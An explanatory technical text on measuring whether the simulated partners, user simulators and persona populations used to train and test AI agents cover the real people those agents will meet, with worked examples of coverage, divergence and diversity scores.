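# Measuring Whether a Training Population Covers the Humans an Agent Will Meet

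## Simulated partners, personas and preference profiles as stand-ins for people

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing actions, such as moving a character in a game, changing an order in a shop's database, or answering a question. Many agents have to work with people, and developers need to train and test them beforehand, so they do most of that work with stand-ins. A stand-in is anything that takes the place of a real person, such as a program that plays the other side of a two-player game, a language model that acts as a customer, or a record of which of two answers somebody would prefer.

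The training population is the set of stand-ins an agent trains with, together with how often each appears. The deployment population is the real people who will use the agent or work with it, together with how often each kind of person appears. Loosely, coverage is how much of the variation in the deployment population is also in the training population. The next section distinguishes the term's several exact meanings. Some stand-ins are used only for testing, and we can also ask how well they cover the deployment population.

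### Why developers use stand-ins

The most obvious reason to use simulated partners is speed. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, ran 4,096 simulated games in parallel on one graphics processor, at about 30,000 frames a second. For their test with people, they recruited 73 players online and paid them an average of $19.46 an hour. Each person played one game of 200 time steps with each agent. If a frame is one time step, the simulator runs about 150 such games a second.

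Cost matters as much. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the price of one human judgement between two answers at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and the price of the same judgement from a language model at less than a cent. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the simulated customer cost 23 cents per conversation at the prices of the time.

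Developers can also rerun a simulated customer from the same instructions as often as they like, with slightly different wording each time, whereas a real customer can bring a complaint for the first time only once. Yao and colleagues use such reruns to see whether an agent that solves a case once will solve it every time.

Testing with simulated people can also reveal an agent's faults before they harm real people. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests the agent that answers customers' questions about their cards. Hand-written tests cover only the situations their writer thought of, while a live trial covers real situations but exposes real customers to the agent's failures. Nubank adds a stage between the two with simulated customers and simulated replies from the bank's systems, so no real account is affected. It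 reports that this makes its cycle of revising, screening and releasing 4.8 times faster.

### A simulated cook

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent improves by trial and error. Its policy is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each possible action, in every situation. Its reward is a number that measures how well it is doing. Lambert's example is a thermostat that gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. It starts by switching the heater on and off at random. After enough trials it may arrive at the policy "on below 70, off otherwise", because that policy collects more reward.

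The standard test for agents that work with a partner is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues built for research in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They have to put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and serve it. Each soup served gives both players a reward of 20. A cook can move in four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of it. Of the five kitchens, one is so cramped that the cooks keep bumping into each other, and another splits the work so that neither can serve a soup alone. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use the game to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners. The rules vary a little, and *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) uses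 tomatoes instead of onions, but the reward is always shared.

The easiest way to give the agent a second cook to practise with is to use a copy of itself, a method called self-play. Self-play has produced agents that beat human experts at Go and other competitive games without meeting a human in training. Carroll and colleagues use a small example to explain why that success need not carry over to cooperation. In a competitive game, the agent plans for an opponent who makes the best reply, and expects to get 3. The human makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In a cooperative game, the agent aims for the option worth 8, which requires the partner to choose well too. The human makes a different choice and both of them get 1. Unlike an opponent's mistakes, a partner's mistakes lower the agent's score, and they lower it more if the agent did not allow for them.

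Copies of one agent can also develop conventions that nobody else shares. Carroll and colleagues mention agents for the cooperative card game Hanabi that came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card is playable, which a human partner would have no way of knowing.

Carroll and colleagues built a simulated cook from recordings of human play. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained a model to predict which action a person took in each situation (behaviour cloning). They did this twice, on separate halves of the recordings, so that they could train an agent with one simulated cook and test it with another. The agent therefore trained with a single model of the players, however much those players differed. Later work, covered in the section on game-playing partners, replaces the single cook with a population.

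### A language model playing a customer

For conversational agents, the stand-in is usually a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. In *τ-bench*, the model playing a customer called Mei Davis receives instructions that the agent never sees: return a water bottle, exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, and if only one of these is possible, do whichever saves more money. The instructions also describe Davis as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The agent, which can look up and change orders, has to learn what Davis wants through conversation while following the shop's rules.

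When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the shop's database matches the one correct final state and whether the agent's messages contained the figures Davis wanted to know. The reward is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes the benchmark as widely adopted and counts 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks in it. The stand-ins are therefore 165 sets of written instructions, acted out by a language model. Yao and colleagues revised each set until it permitted only one correct outcome. This makes scoring quick and objective, but it largely excludes customers who have not decided what they want, who are presumably common at a real help desk.

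Developers can base simulated customers on records of real ones instead of inventing them. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) starts from real technical-support conversations, has a language model write a description of each customer's problem and personality, and trains another model to produce the customer's next message from that description and the conversation so far. This kind of simulator can learn ways of talking that no scriptwriter would think of. But it learns only from customers who contacted support and whose conversations the company kept.

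### Raters, personas and reward models

For many tasks, such as advising somebody who has lost enthusiasm for their career, nobody can write the reward down as a rule. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the reward from people's choices. Lambert divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then ask people which of several answers they prefer and train a reward model on these comparisons. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model.

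A reward model takes a request and an answer and returns a number. In the version that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used, the difference between two scores translates into the chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point for A means about 73%. Once trained, the model can score any number of new answers that no rater ever looks at. It stands in for the raters, who themselves stand in for the users.

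Those raters can be few. To train OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early assistant of this kind, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. For most comparisons they had only one contractor's opinion. They acknowledged that the people they were aligning the models to included these contractors, the researchers who wrote the instructions, and the customers whose requests the contractors judged. They wrote that the contractors were "clearly not representative of the full spectrum of people" whom the models would affect.

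One response is to simulate the raters. *PERSONA* (2024) builds 1,586 fictional people from samples of US census data, uses a language model to add psychological details, and then has a language model play each person and choose between answers. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) starts from real people's answers to a long-running international survey of values, because collecting comparisons directly from people all over the world is hard. It takes 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and uses language models to turn each respondent's answers into invented requests, each with one reply that the respondent should like and one that they should not. This produces about 500,000 comparisons, none of which the 2,000 respondents made themselves. The 100 respondents from each country match its mix of sex, age and education, but other characteristics, such as religion or living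 in the countryside, are left to chance.

### What an average can hide

In each of these cases the developer decides who is in the training population. Nobody decides who turns up after release. Zhang and colleagues write the usual training goal as an average: the reward an agent can expect with a partner drawn from the training population. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, write the goal that matters as the same average taken over the human population. If people come in n kinds, the two averages are

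training score = q₁V₁ + q₂V₂ + … + qₙVₙ

deployment score = p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + … + pₙVₙ

Here V₁ is the reward the agent earns with people of kind 1, q₁ is their share of the training population, and p₁ is their share of the deployment population. If the developer leaves out kind 2, q₂ is zero and V₂ drops out of the training score. The agent may still do well with these people if what it learned with others carries over, but training does not optimize for V₂, and tests on the same stand-ins cannot show that it is low.

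Developers can easily overlook a group of users that their stand-ins leave out. Suppose an agent completes 90% of tasks for nineteen users in twenty and 20% for the twentieth. Its true average is 86.5%, but it scores 90% when tested on stand-ins that include nobody like the twentieth user. The 3.5-point gap could pass for ordinary noise, even though the agent mostly fails for one user in twenty. Adding the group to the test would not be enough, since 86.5% also looks respectable. The developer would also have to report the group's score separately, which requires knowing that the group exists.

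### The parts of a coverage measurement

Measuring coverage starts with naming the deployment population specifically enough that somebody could sample it. "Users" is too vague. Nubank's customers in Brazil who ask about a bank card could be sampled, as could people who bring a coding task to an assistant in English, who are one of the groups in Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*.

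The next step is to choose the features that describe a person. For a cook, they might be the routes taken through the kitchen and how often the cook passes onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it. Mehri and colleagues describe the user's side of a conversation under six headings, including how the person makes requests, how much background they volunteer and what tone they take. For preference data, the features might be survey answers or demographic facts such as age and country. This choice limits every later step, because two people who differ only in ways the features don't capture will count as the same person. For example, a pool of raters can match a country perfectly on age and sex and still contain nobody who is impatient.

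The developer then needs a reference sample, a set of real people who represent the deployment population. Mehri and colleagues drew 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million real exchanges with an AI assistant. Agarwal and colleagues used a survey with nationally representative samples. A reference sample can also have gaps, and if the same kind of person is missing from both the sample and the training population, the comparison won't reveal it.

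Mehri and colleagues sort real and simulated conversations into groups of similar behaviour and compare the share of each that falls into every group. A simulator can leave out things that real users do, or do things that real users hardly ever do, and a good score distinguishes these two errors. Because two samples of real people will never match exactly, Mehri and colleagues also measure the distance between two sets of real users, the human-to-human baseline, and compare the simulators' distances with it.

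The last part is to check whether the score predicts results with people. Alcobaça and colleagues compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each of four released versions of Nubank's card-delivery agent. They graded both sets for the same five kinds of failure and checked whether the simulated conversations ranked the versions in the same order as the real ones. Most developers will find this check the hardest part to arrange before release, because it requires real people to use the agent, and they turned to stand-ins to avoid that cost and risk.

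## What it means for a training population to cover real users

Researchers use "coverage" for several different properties of a training population, and a population can have one of them without the others. Suppose an online shop's support agent serves four types of customer. Type 1 customers state the whole problem in their first message. Type 2 give each detail only when the agent asks for it. Type 3 change their minds after making a request. Type 4 state the whole problem at once, like type 1, but write in a mixture of two languages. The developer can train the agent with any of three simulated populations:

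| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Invented types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | none |
| Population A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | none |
| Population B | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | none |
| Population C | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% | three, with 20% each |

No real customer belongs to any of C's three invented types. Users of one type might thank the agent effusively in every message, a habit that Mehri and colleagues found much more often in simulated users than in real ones.

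### Four meanings of coverage

Diversity is how much the members of a population differ from one another. It is often expressed as the effective number of types, exp(−q₁ ln q₁ − … − qₙ ln qₙ), where q₁ is the share of type 1 in the training population. If all types are equally common, this equals the number of types, so B has 4 and C has 5. A has about 2.5, because most of its members belong to one type. The real customers have 3.1. C is therefore the most diverse of the three, although 60% of its members resemble nobody who will contact the shop.

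Support coverage is the share of real users whose type appears in the training population at all, and the missing mass is the rest. B has full support coverage. A has a missing mass of 5%, and C, which lacks types 3 and 4, has 20%.

Density match is how closely the frequency of each customer type in the training population matches its frequency among real users. A does best on this measure. B includes every type, but it has half as many type 1 customers as it should and five times as many type 4 customers.

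A training population has response coverage if it requires every response the agent will need. If the agent reads both languages equally well, type 4 customers need the same treatment as type 1, so population A teaches the agent everything it needs even though type 4 is missing. Population C leaves out type 3, the only real customers whose requests the agent should confirm before acting. But if one of C's invented types insists on confirming every step, the agent may still learn to confirm. Response coverage depends on the task and the agent as well as on the people. A later section formalizes it as the minimum coverage set.

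### Distances between two sets of frequencies

The simplest measure of density match is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. For A the differences are 10, 0, 5 and 5 points, so the distance is 0.10, which means 10% of A's members would have to change type to make the frequencies right. B's distance is 0.30.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses ratios instead of differences. With p₁ for the real share of type 1, the forward version is

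forward KL = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + … + pₙ ln(pₙ/qₙ)

If a type has real customers but no stand-ins, the formula divides by zero and the result is infinite, as it is for A. For B it is about 0.24 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The backward version swaps p and q, so it is infinite when a population contains a type with no real customers.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite. It averages the KL divergence of each population from the midpoint of the two (for A, 55% type 1, 30% type 2, 12.5% type 3 and 2.5% type 4), and it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

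| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of types | 2.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Missing mass | 5% | 0% | 20% |
| Total variation distance | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Forward KL (nats) | infinite | 0.24 | infinite |
| Backward KL (nats) | 0.07 | 0.31 | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon (nats) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.32 |

Total variation, backward KL and Jensen–Shannon rank A above B, while missing mass and forward KL rank B above A. They disagree because of type 4. Total variation counts A's five-point shortfall on type 4 the same as its five-point shortfall on type 3, even though the agent has practised with type 3 customers and never with type 4 customers.

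Forward KL is usually finite even when a population misses a type, because researchers add a small constant to every count before they calculate it. Mehri and colleagues, who sort conversations into 500 groups, add 1/500 to each count. With four types, the same rule adds 1/4 to each count. If A has 1,000 members, its forward KL then falls from infinity to 0.23, slightly better than B's. If A has 100,000 members in the same shares, its forward KL is 0.46. A finite forward KL therefore doesn't show that no type is missing, so a developer should report the missing mass next to it.

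The scores also rank actual simulators differently. In *Mine, Sample, Render*, Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026) had language models play users with coding tasks and compared them with real users by Mehri and colleagues' method. GPT-5.5, given no description of whom to play, reached 63% of the behaviour groups that real users fell into. The smaller GPT-5-mini, given sampled descriptions of behaviour, reached 51%, but its forward KL was slightly better (0.518 against 0.526). Triaridis and colleagues call the share of groups reached "coverage", but this measure counts every group equally, however many people are in it. A would score 75% on it because it reaches three of the four types, although it covers 95% of the customers.

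### Precision and recall

Researchers who evaluate image generators met the same problem earlier. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) describes two programs that scored similarly on a standard one-number measure. One drew convincing handwritten digits but only some of the ten, while the other drew all ten badly. The paper proposes replacing the single score with two, precision and recall.

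In the simplest version, precision is the share of stand-ins whose type occurs among real users, and recall (the same as support coverage) is the share of real users whose type occurs among the stand-ins. A has 100% precision and 95% recall, and C has 40% precision and 80% recall. B has 100% on both, even though its type frequencies differ greatly from those of real users.

Sajjadi and colleagues take frequencies into account by defining a curve of precision against recall. A training population has precision α at recall β if the same mix of people makes up a fraction α of the stand-ins and a fraction β of the real users. If we discard 40% of B's type 2 customers, 70% of its type 3 and 90% of its type 4, the half that remains has exactly the real frequencies, so B has a precision of 0.5 at a recall of 1. A's recall is at most 0.95, where its precision is 0.63. Where precision and recall are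 equal, both are one minus the total variation distance, so they are 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B.

### Features that vary continuously

Most features of people vary by degree. If the feature is a customer's average number of words per message, hardly any stand-in will match a real customer exactly, so the measurement needs a rule for how close is close enough. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) base the rule on the distances between real data points. They draw a ball around each real point, with a radius equal to the distance to its k-th nearest real neighbour. A real point is covered if at least one stand-in lies inside its ball, and coverage is the share of real points that are covered.

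Suppose five real customers write 4, 6, 9, 20 and 60 words per message, two simulated customers write 7 and 21, and k = 1. The 4-word customer's nearest real neighbour writes 6 words, so the ball runs from 2 to 6 and contains no simulated customer. The other four balls each contain one, so coverage is 80%. But the 60-word customer's nearest real neighbour is 40 words away, so that ball runs from 20 to 100 and includes the 21-word simulated customer. The rule therefore counts the 60-word customer as covered by a simulated customer 39 words away, but counts the 4-word customer as not covered even though one is only 3 words away. Unusual people are easier to cover under this rule because their neighbours are distant, which makes the balls around them large. This is a serious weakness if the purpose is to find out whether unusual people are missing.

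The older alternative, however, is more easily distorted by outliers. It draws the balls around the generated points, so a single outlying stand-in can have an enormous ball that contains many real people. When Naeem and colleagues added outliers to sets of generated images, the older recall score rose by more than 11% on one dataset and 15% on another, while their own score rose by less than 2%.

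A perfect population doesn't score 100% either. Naeem and colleagues derive the expected coverage when N real points and M stand-ins come from the same distribution:

expected coverage = 1 − [(N−1)(N−2)…(N−k)] / [(M+N−1)(M+N−2)…(M+N−k)]

When stand-ins are drawn from the real population itself, expected coverage approaches 1 − 1/2ᵏ for large samples of equal size, which is 50% for k = 1 and about 97% for k = 5. But a hundred such stand-ins would cover only about 9% of 5,000 real users at k = 5. Two coverage figures are comparable only if k and both sample sizes are the same.

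*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) uses "behavioral coverage" for a different measure, which its persona-writing system optimizes. The system describes each user by 19 features, such as words per turn and how often they push back. It then computes the average distance from each real user to the nearest persona and the average distance from each persona to the nearest real user, adds the two, and scales the sum so that 1 is best and 0 is worst. On the five customers above, the two stand-ins score about 0.80. Adding a third who writes 300 words per message leaves Naeem and colleagues' coverage at 80% but drops this score to 0, because that stand-in is so far from every real customer. In the terms used here, the score combines support coverage with precision.

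### What a gap can cost

Let the agent's loss with a customer be a number between 0 and 1, such as its failure rate, and let L₁ be its average loss with type 1. The training and deployment losses are averages like the two scores in the previous section, with L in place of V. The deployment loss is the sum of two parts, one from the types that the training population contains and one from the types it lacks.

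For a type it contains, p₁L₁ equals (p₁/q₁) × q₁L₁. Let R be the largest of the ratios p/q among these types. Replacing every ratio with R can only increase the sum, so the contained types contribute at most R times the training loss. For a missing type nothing is known about the loss except that it is at most 1, so the missing types contribute at most the missing mass. Together:

deployment loss ≤ R × training loss + missing mass

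*A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2015) proves a more general result for groups of classifiers that vote, and it takes this form when there is only one classifier.

A's ratios are 0.83, 1 and 1.5, so R is 1.5 and the deployment loss is at most 1.5 times the training loss plus 5 points. B has an R of 2, from type 1, and no missing mass, so its deployment loss is at most twice the training loss. If the agent fails with 5% of its simulated customers, the limits are 12.5% for A and 10% for B. The deployment loss can reach either limit. It reaches A's when the agent fails with half the type 3 customers and all the type 4 customers.

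Total variation gives another limit. Turning A into the real population means changing the type of 10% of its members, and each change can raise that member's loss by at most 1, so the deployment loss is at most the training loss plus 0.10. For B, it is at most the training loss plus 0.30. Using whichever limit is lower for each population, B has the better guarantee when the training loss is below 10%, and A does above that. Full support therefore helps most when the agent already does well with the people it trains with. But if the rare customers are difficult, the same training loss is harder to reach with B.

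These limits assume that the agent's loss with a simulated customer of type 3 is the same as its loss with a real one. This is a strong assumption, because a population can have the right share of type 3 customers even if they all pursue the wrong goal. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as pursuing a different goal or approving broken work, and tested whether four existing sets of scores detected them. The best two sets detected six of the ten, and one, which compares overall patterns of behaviour, detected none.

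The deployment loss is also an average, so it can hide failures in a small group, as in the earlier example of one user in twenty. It can also lead a developer to choose the wrong agent. Suppose an agent trained with A succeeds with 90% of customers of types 1 to 3 and 30% of type 4, which makes 87% overall, while an agent trained with B succeeds with 86% of every type. A developer who compares the averages will release the first agent, which fails 70% of type 4 customers.

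### Matching frequencies or including rare users

Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persona Generators* that developers should aim for support coverage. They say that critical failures often come from rare users with extreme behaviour, and that leaving these users out hardly changes a density score because there are so few of them. They call density matching "fundamentally unsuited for stress-testing". *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) aims for density match instead. It favours personas whose questionnaire answers are more common among real people than among the candidate personas, then matches the selected personas to real respondents in finer detail.

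Density match is clearly the right aim for predicting how a country would vote, since a population like B would give 5% of the people a quarter of the votes. Paglieri and colleagues have the stronger argument when the goal is to find faults before release, because a test without type 4 can't reveal a fault that affects only type 4.

Training is less clear-cut. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to cope with icy roads. Ice is rare and hard to see. Training mostly on icy roads gives the car plenty of practice, but the car may also learn that ice is common and drive too slowly in fair weather.

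The same thing can happen in the shop. Once the agent has the details of a request, it can act immediately or ask the customer to confirm. Suppose acting immediately earns 1 with most customers but 0 with type 3, who change their minds, while asking earns 0.8 with everybody because it wastes a little time. With real customers, acting immediately is the better policy because it earns 0.85 on average. In B, where a quarter of customers are type 3, it earns only 0.75, so the agent learns to ask everyone. An agent trained on A learns the right policy here, even though A has no type 4 customers.

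If type 3 customers could be identified from their first message, the agent could confirm with them alone, and their share in training wouldn't matter. Jiang and colleagues prove more generally that changing the frequencies leaves the best policy unchanged if the agent can tell from what it has seen which case it is in, and if training includes every case that occurs in reality. Frequencies therefore matter when the agent must act without knowing whom it is dealing with, while including every real case matters either way. Their method, SAMPLR, still oversamples rare cases but replaces the result of each training step with one drawn according to the real frequencies, given what the agent has seen so far. It avoided the excessive caution in their experiments, but it requires knowing or at least estimating those frequencies.

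Adding difficult users to training doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn to help them. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents with "weak" simulated users, who don't tell the agent everything it needs. On one customer-service benchmark, a small model trained this way showed a smaller drop in performance from strong users to weak ones, but only because it did worse with strong users. Variety taken from real conversations has worked better. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, agents trained with its personas succeeded 23% more often with live users than the default agents did. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), people preferred an assistant trained with a simulator learned from real users over one trained with a role-playing language model in 57.3% of comparisons.

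With current simulators, the two aims conflict less than the argument suggests. When Triaridis and colleagues sampled descriptions of behaviour at roughly their real frequencies, the share of real behaviour groups that GPT-5.5 reached rose from 63% to 78%. Paglieri and colleagues optimized only for spread, but their personas also matched the frequencies of real personality-test answers better than four alternatives did. By default, language models produce such similar users that adding variety can improve both scores. Some kinds of variety don't help, however. When Triaridis and colleagues instead gave GPT-5.5 personas from a ready-made collection, the share of groups reached fell to 58.5% and the forward KL rose slightly. The choice between A and B arises only once a population is about as varied as real people are.

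### Reweighting a population later

Paglieri and colleagues also argue that a developer who starts with full support loses nothing, because "one can always subsequently re-sample the population" to match any desired frequencies. Weighting each member of B by p/q (2 for type 1, 1.2 for type 2, 0.6 for type 3 and 0.2 for type 4) gives shares of 50, 30, 15 and 5%. No weighting can do this for A, because it has no type 4 customers. The argument is right in this respect, and it is a good reason to prefer B to A.

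But calculating the weights requires p, the real frequencies. A developer who built B because nobody knew how common each type was would have to find out before reweighting it later. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation* uses the same ratio for its weights, so it first has to estimate the distribution of human answers from survey data.

Uneven weights also waste data, since a few heavily weighted members dominate the result and chance differences among them carry more influence. The effective sample size measures the waste. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) explains it as a percentage: at one half, a weighted sample is as useful as an unweighted sample half as large. For known weights it is approximately

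effective share = 1 / (q₁w₁² + … + qₙwₙ²)

where w₁ is the weight of type 1. For B this is 1/1.46, or 68%, so 1,000 simulated customers are worth about 685. That is a modest price. Now suppose the personas vary in ten independent characteristics, and each is as unevenly distributed among real people, and as evenly among the personas, as the four types are here. The effective share becomes 1/1.46¹⁰, and 1,000 personas are worth about 23.

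*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, in a fairly general setting, accurate reweighting needs a sample of about exp(forward KL). That is barely more than 1 for B, but it grows exponentially with the divergence, which adds up over independent characteristics. A common remedy is to cap the largest weights, as discussed in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026). Capping makes the result less variable, but the weighted shares no longer match the real ones.

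Reweighting is also easier for a test than for an agent. The developer can quickly recalculate a test score, but an agent that learned from B to ask everybody for confirmation will keep asking until somebody retrains it. Nobody can verify that the condition of full support holds. Paglieri and colleagues acknowledge that the true range of human attitudes is unknown. They measure support within the range of possible answers to a questionnaire, along two or three dimensions that a language model usually chose.

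### The choice of features

All the scores in this section depend on how the developer describes people. If the shop's records don't include language, type 4 customers look the same as type 1. The real shares become 55, 30 and 15%, and A, with 60, 30 and 10%, now has no missing mass. Its total variation distance halves to 0.05 and its forward KL falls from infinity to 0.01, though the agent and its customers haven't changed. Merging types can never increase any of these three numbers, so a developer can improve the scores by describing people less precisely. Splitting types has the opposite effect. With enough detail, every customer is a separate type and the missing mass approaches 100%.

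The features used in a comparison can change which simulator looks closest to real users. Mehri and colleagues compared simulated coding users with real ones twice, once using the full text of the conversations and once using written descriptions of how the user behaved. On the full text, both simulators seemed close to real users, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.054 for GPT-5.4 and 0.042 for Claude Haiku 4.5. On the descriptions, GPT-5.4 was closer, with 0.248 compared with 0.427 for Claude Haiku. Mehri and colleagues attribute the low full-text figures to shared vocabulary and subject matter, which is plausible because the simulators had received the real users' goals.

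Automatically computed features cause similar problems. Naeem and colleagues measured the coverage of a program that generates recordings of spoken digits. They used a neural network to turn pictures of the sounds into numerical features. Coverage was 2% with a network trained on photographs and 65% with an untrained one. The higher figure fitted the generated recordings better, since they included a variety of digits.

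One way to choose features, based on response coverage, is to include any that should change how the agent treats people or that make it do worse with some of them. In the shop, the developer would check how well the agent handles messages in two languages before leaving language out of the description. This check requires messages from type 4 customers, and a developer with only population A has none.

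## Diversity scores computed on the training population alone

Diversity scores measure how much the members of a training population differ from one another, so a developer can compute them without data from real users. This explains much of their appeal, but it is also their main weakness, because a developer can raise any of them by inventing people unlike any real user.

Suppose the shop writes 16 personas. A language model answers a questionnaire in the role of each one, and the developer condenses each persona's answers into two numbers between 0 and 1, one for patience and one for familiarity with technology. Each persona is now a point in a square, and a diversity score measures how well the points are spread.

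### Distances, hulls and gaps

The average pairwise distance adds up the distances between all pairs of personas and divides by the number of pairs:

average distance = (sum of the distances between all pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The minimum pairwise distance is the distance between the two most similar personas. Another score is the area (or volume, with more than two axes) of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the points. Dispersion is the largest distance from any spot in the square to its nearest persona, and lower is better.

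*Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) compares two arrangements of 16 points in a square, an even four-by-four grid and one with four identical points in each corner. The table adds a third population, with 12 identical personas in the centre and one in each corner.

| | Even grid | Four corners | Centre and outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Minimum distance | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
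| Hull area | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dispersion (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Vendi score, narrow similarity | 12.9 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Vendi score, broad similarity | 3.1 | 3.5 | 1.9 |

Average distance ranks the four-corners population first, and no other arrangement of 16 points scores higher, although that population contains only four different people, all of them extreme. The hull area is 1 in every case because four outliers are enough to extend the hull to the edges, even if the other 12 personas are copies of one another.

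The minimum distance has the opposite fault, because a single duplicate determines its value. If one persona in the middle of the grid becomes a copy of its neighbour, the minimum falls from 0.33 to 0, while the average falls only from 0.714 to 0.711.

Dispersion is harder to improve with duplicates or a few outliers, but a developer can improve it by adding impossible people. If the axes were age and years of work experience, an even grid would include 20-year-olds with 40 years of experience. Removing them would shrink the hull and enlarge the largest gap, so both scores would get worse as the population became more realistic.

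### The Vendi score

The Vendi score extends the effective number of types to people who don't fall into separate types. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start with a similarity for every pair of items, which is 1 for identical items and 0 for completely different ones. They arrange these similarities in an n × n matrix and divide it by n. The eigenvalues of the result, written λ₁ to λₙ, are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of the shares of the types in the earlier formula:

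Vendi score = exp(−λ₁ ln λ₁ − … − λₙ ln λₙ)

For two personas with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 2 if the personas have nothing in common, 1 if they are identical, and about 1.75 if their similarity is 0.5. Copying every persona ten times leaves the score unchanged, as it should.

The result depends heavily on how the developer defines similarity. In the table, the narrow version is exp(−9d²), where d is the distance between two personas, and it gives neighbours in the grid a similarity of 0.37. The broad version, exp(−d²), gives them 0.89. The grid scores much higher than the four corners under the narrow version, but the corners score higher under the broad one. Neither version is wrong in itself. The developer has to decide how different two customers must be to count as two people, and can't determine that from the training population.

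Cosine similarity, which is often used to compare texts, can be negative. Two people with exactly opposite positions have a similarity of −1, and the formula then gives a Vendi score of 1, the same score two identical people would get. Mironov and Prokhorenkova give a milder example with three points on a circle, where moving one point further from the other two lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916.

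They propose that a diversity score should rise whenever any distance grows, rise when a distinct item replaces a duplicate, and change smoothly. None of the scores they reviewed meets all three requirements. They constructed two that do, but both take too long to compute for practical use. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) has since proved that another score meets all three, provided the distances are straight-line distances. A score like this avoids the odd rankings above, but absurd personas can still raise it.

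Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 scores in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built series of datasets that differed in the number of topics, in how evenly the texts were spread over the topics, or in how different the topics were, and checked whether each score ranked the datasets correctly. On Wikipedia sentences, the best score was graph entropy, which is computed after linking the texts into a network. Its average rank correlation with the correct order was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. Hull volume came last. Su and colleagues advise against average pairwise distance, the most widely used score. They tested sentences rather than personas, and some results changed with the model that turned the text into numbers, so the ranking is a rough guide for scoring personas.

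### Variation in what game agents do

A developer can measure the diversity of simulated game partners directly from their actions, without a questionnaire. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2021) introduced expected action variation, which is roughly the probability that two agents drawn at random from the population would act differently in the same situation. It is calculated from the total variation distance between the agents' action probabilities. If one cook fetches an onion with probability 0.9, another does so with probability 0.3, and both otherwise wait, their distance in that situation is 0.6. The score combines these distances over pairs of agents and over situations that come up in simulated games. It runs from 0, when all agents act alike, to 1, when no two ever choose the same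 action.

In all four games that McKee and colleagues studied, larger populations had higher expected action variation, even though nobody had trained the agents to differ. The extra variety helped in only two of the games, Overcooked and Capture the Flag, where agents from larger populations did better. Most of the gain came from the first increases in population size. In Capture the Flag, their Elo rating, the kind used in chess, rose from 751 for an agent trained with copies of itself to 1,123 for populations of eight and 1,145 for sixteen. In a game about harvesting apples and another about navigating traffic, agents from populations of eight earned no more than agents trained with copies of themselves. The partners in these tests were other agents, not people.

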